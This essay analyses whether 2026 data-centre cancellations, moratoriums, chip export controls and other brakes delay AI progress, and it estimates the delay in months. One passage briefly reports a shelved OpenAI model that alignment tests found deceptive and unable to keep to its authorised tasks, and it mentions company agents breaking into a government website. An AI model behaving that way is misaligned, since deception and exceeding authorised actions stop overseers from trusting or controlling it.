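Two other trackers count only canceled projects. Relae, a climate company, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*. Local governments refused seven and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the value of the canceled projects at $64 billion. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a value twice as high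 for the same quarter, and Heatmap considers even that an undercount because about 40% of projects never disclose their cost.

| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Projects blocked or delayed | 75 projects, $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, via TechSpot | April to June | Projects blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
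| Relae, via McLaren | July to September | Projects stopped | 16 projects, $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September | Investment cancelled | About $130 billion |
| Heatmap | January to September | Investment cancelled | At least $260 billion |

#### Moratoriums

Many towns and counties have also temporarily stopped considering new data centres. The watchdog Good Jobs First counted more than 54 county and municipal moratoriums adopted by the spring, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In late July the Bipartisan Policy Center identified 54 local moratoriums, according to S&P Global (2026), while Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reported that 100 or more places had approved one. The blog Interconnected counted only moratoriums in force and found 37, most of them lasting one year.

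*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) points out that officials usually want time to write rules. Some now act before anyone has proposed a data centre. For example, Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium until 2031 because officials were worried about the county's water supply (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026).

States have been more hesitant. Maine's legislature voted to bar permits for large data centres until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April because it made no exception for a $550 million project in a former mill town. In July New York became the first state with a moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a halt of up to a year on state environmental permits for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 40,000 American homes.

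Texas matters more because about a quarter of America's planned AI construction is there, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott signed a twenty-year tax break for data centres in 2015, but on 21 September 2026, six weeks before an election, he ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing them permits. An automated filing system kept approving construction permits until two advocacy groups noticed. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, predicted that he would lift the order after the vote. Abbott lost, and the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026). One of the first went to a gas-fired power plant for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre.

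The pause lasted eight weeks. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and has promised her own moratorium, which would last until the legislature passes protections for residents. She could replace Abbott's directives immediately, but most laws passed in the spring would not take effect until September.

#### Congress and the ballot

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres that draw more than 20 megawatts at peak and use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. Construction could resume once Congress had passed comprehensive AI legislation. (Sanders's September bill with Greg Casar, which would ban superintelligence, is separate.) The moratorium bill has made little progress. But Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, has since called for a national moratorium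 too, and his party takes control of the House in January.

The November ballot results were much less ambiguous. Ten states held 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes towns there that banned data centres above 25 megawatts and others that banned them altogether. A Wisconsin community decided that voters must approve any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

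Voters in Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Places that hold such votes are not typical, since someone there objected strongly enough to get the question on the ballot. But the national figures are similar, with 76% of voters in an NBC exit poll saying they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

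### What the opponents want

Most opponents of data centres expect the problems that any large factory might cause its neighbours, including higher electricity bills, a strain on the water supply and constant noise from cooling systems and generators. Interconnected found that officials most often gave zoning as the reason for a moratorium, followed by community opposition and the effect on water or energy; human extinction was not among the leading reasons.

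Fear of AI plays some part in local opposition to data centres. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* lists job losses to AI among residents' worries, and Brookings describes a general distrust of AI and big technology companies, for which a data centre is a convenient target. Residents of Piqua can vote on what Meta builds next to them, though not on what it trains. How much this distrust contributes is unknown. The NBC poll found that 56% of voters considered "AI and data centres" a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but the question didn't distinguish voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about superintelligence.

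The difference matters because developers can resolve complaints about bills. Since May, Maryland has required data centres to pay for their own energy upgrades. Hinojosa wants developers to prove that households won't pay more for power or water, and after winning she told CNN, "It is not that I hate data centers." If companies meet conditions like hers, many of today's opponents will have what they asked for, construction will continue, and pause advocates will have to find new allies.

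The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is an attempt to join the two causes by using a popular halt to construction to force Congress to pass a law on AI. That law might not slow AI development, because the bill calls for "safety and prosperity", which an accelerationist could also support.

Rapid data-centre construction provoked a backlash, roughly as the switching argument predicts, even without a disaster. Pause advocates didn't have to lobby for more data centres to cause it, because companies had their own reasons to build quickly. The episode offers a more useful lesson to accelerationists. If developers had agreed early on to pay for their own power lines and stop asking local officials to sign secrecy agreements, they might have kept some of the goodwill they have lost.

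### From cancelled projects to months of delay

A billion dollars of cancelled construction says nothing directly about time. To convert one into the other, suppose that the world's computing capacity doubles every *T* months and that developers never build a share *f* of what they would otherwise have built. At any moment the world then has 1 − *f* times the capacity it would have had. It reaches every level late, by however long capacity takes to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*):

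delay = *T* × log₂(1/(1 − *f*)).

For *T*, the research group Epoch AI has the best estimate. You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That measures additions to capacity and not the total, but the total has grown at nearly the same rate, 2.6-fold in a year according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. With a nine-month doubling, the formula gives these delays:

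| Share never built | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months |
| 20% | 2.9 months |
| 30% | 4.6 months |
| 50% | 9 months |

Even if opponents permanently prevented half of all construction worldwide, they would set computing power back by only nine months.

#### One bad year and slower growth

The formula assumes that developers lose the same share of their construction every year. If they lose it in only one year, they partly catch up. Say capacity would have grown from 100 to 250 in one year and to 625 by the end of the next. If opponents prevent 30% of the first year's additions, capacity reaches 205 instead of 250, which puts it about 2.6 months behind. If developers then add as much as planned in the second year, capacity reaches 580 instead of 625, and the delay shrinks to one month.

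Slower growth has the opposite effect. If capacity doubles every twelve months instead of every nine, it takes 48 months rather than 36 to reach sixteen times its starting level. By then the delay is a year, and it grows by a month for every four that pass.

A rule that makes every future project slower or more expensive could therefore cause more delay than many cancellations. Aton reports that the patchwork of local rules is already adding time and cost, though nobody has measured how much. A moratorium that expires after a year and leaves no lasting rules would resemble the single bad year.

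#### Putting numbers on the opposition

America's largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. Heatmap had counted $260 billion of cancellations by September. Even if developers would have spent all of that $260 billion this year and moved none of it elsewhere, the cancellations would have cut the year's investment by about 25%. If that happened every year, the delay would be about 3.7 months.

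The 25% figure is only a rough estimate. It would be lower if it accounted for developers spending a large project's money over several years, and higher if it included the projects with undisclosed costs.

Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity, according to Stanciuc. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. On these figures, if every state likely to restrict data centres banned all new projects and developers built none of them elsewhere, the world would lose about 32% of its new capacity, a delay of about five months, though no state has proposed anything so severe.

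#### From computing power to AI

Having less computing power slows AI progress only to the extent that progress depends on computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take a person. In their model, if computing power grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows around 2028, they project that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029.

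Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that researchers find better algorithms only as fast as their computing power for experiments allows. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a future in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without more chips. They tested it on evidence from only two families of AI models.

If algorithms improve regardless of computing power, the delays shrink. At the rate Carlsmith cited, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. Combined with a nine-month doubling of capacity, that has the same effect as capacity doubling every 4.2 months, so losing 30% of construction would delay progress by only 2.2 months instead of 4.6.

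Companies also choose how to use their chips. A company that lost a fifth of its planned capacity could protect its research by charging customers more or limiting how much they use its models.

Limiting construction has an advantage over limiting training because it also holds back computing power, which leaves less of the hardware overhang that worried Belrose. This works only if chipmakers slow down as well, or if the surplus chips can't be used elsewhere.

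### Why the real delay is probably smaller

None of the trackers can measure how many of the lost projects would have opened on time without opposition, and stopping a project that had no power supply changes very little. In February 2026, before most of the year's cancellations, the research firm Sightline Climate examined 140 data centres due to open that year, with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts. It expected 30–50% of them to be late (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Community opposition was one reason, but so were shortages of power and grid equipment. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reported that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although a data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build.

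Data Center Watch's totals also combine blocked projects with delayed ones. If a developer opens a $2 billion data centre three months late, the total rises by the full $2 billion. By Heatmap's count, about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled, so the other half may still go ahead. Some developers are suing to overturn refusals.

Some data center projects move when they meet local opposition. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes one that was opposed in Memphis and moved across the state line. Robert Montejo, a lawyer for developers, told S&P Global that broad moratoriums can push investment towards places with more predictable rules. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the AI Now Institute, which wants a moratorium, cites the same problem as a reason to make it federal.

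A federal moratorium could send projects abroad. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the return on a data centre and concludes that the time it takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. A country that connected data centres quickly would therefore appeal to developers blocked by an American moratorium. Moving would still take time, which would count as a delay under the formula even if developers eventually built everything.

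Opposition has had no clear effect on total capacity so far. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In August 2026, *Data Center Expansion Finds Its Contours* (Vincent, 2026) summarised research by three firms, which found that construction and investment were still accelerating.

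Most data centres cancelled in 2026 would have opened in 2027 or 2028, so the cancellations can't have done much to slow the models released this year. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index and scored higher than the earlier trend predicted, but this doesn't prove that the opposition has failed.

### What has sped AI up

The biggest change of pace in Epoch AI's data came in 2023, when new computing capacity grew about sixfold, doubling every 4.6 months. OpenAI had just released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip. Commercial success explains that surge better than any campaign for speed, since e/acc was then little more than a year old and had no money or lobbyists.

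Starting in 2024, growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, well before data centres became a national political issue. The doubling time rose from 4.6 months to nine, a slowdown far larger than local opponents could plausibly take credit for, though 2023 is an extreme year to compare with. One likely reason is that companies can no longer expand just by renting more chips. They have to build data centres and wait for chip factories, and Epoch AI expects these longer waits to slow growth even if nobody objects.

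Governments have helped the industry, more because of business interests than accelerationist writing. Texas passed its tax break seven years before e/acc existed. The Trump administration has promoted faster permits and more energy production. Industry super PACs have mostly tried to prevent new restrictions, which maintains the pace of development but doesn't increase it. If any campaigners clearly sped up AI, it may have been the early safety advocates who helped the founders of AI companies find funding.

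### Brakes that governments and companies applied

Chip controls, a shelved release and European law have also slowed parts of the industry, and campaigners played a different role in each.

#### American chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Until recently, Chinese companies could get around the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

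Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The Business Times reported this in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources. If they are right, Moonshot would fall further behind with every release, as in the example of capacity that doubles every twelve months. That would slow Moonshot more than local opposition has slowed any company.

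But this is a forecast, and people close to Moonshot have reason to stress the harm if they want softer rules. Chips also get past the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

Officials adopted the controls to keep an advantage over China's military, and public campaigning had almost nothing to do with the decision. Advocates of AI safety did have some influence through policy research, since Open Philanthropy was the main early funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre that had proposed similar controls before 2022. Because the controls hold back only China, which does not have the strongest models, they do little to slow the most advanced systems. Their licences and inspections might still help a government enforce a future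 treaty.

#### OpenAI's shelved model

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned plans to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

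Shelving the model delayed public access only briefly, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It may not have delayed development at all, since OpenAI had already trained the model and could learn from its failures, whereas a pause would have stopped the training too.

The news came 16 days after the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development, and in the same month as Jacob Coxon's resignation and the disclosure of the Medicare breach. Any of these could have made OpenAI more careful. The test results alone could have done so too, because a company whose agents had broken into a government website would not want to sell a model that was harder to control. No evidence connects the decision to protests. Campaigners may have influenced it indirectly by making it embarrassing for a company to ignore its own safety standards, but so may journalists,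 regulators and staff.

#### European powers over models

The European Commission's new powers make it one of the few authorities that could legally take a leading model off the market. The risk of removal could make companies test models for longer before releasing them in Europe, but there is no good estimate of how much time that would add.

The EU's AI Act is the best case for the influence of open campaigning. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, barely dealt with general-purpose models, and the Future of Life Institute and other groups lobbied to include them. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the most powerful models with a code of conduct, while researchers and civil society groups publicly argued for keeping the rules. The binding rules survived, but campaigners can claim only part of the credit, because the European Parliament had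 also wanted them and ChatGPT's success had made the subject hard to avoid.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in PauseAI's proposal. But a company that exceeds that threshold must only notify the Commission, assess the risks and try to reduce them, and can then carry on.
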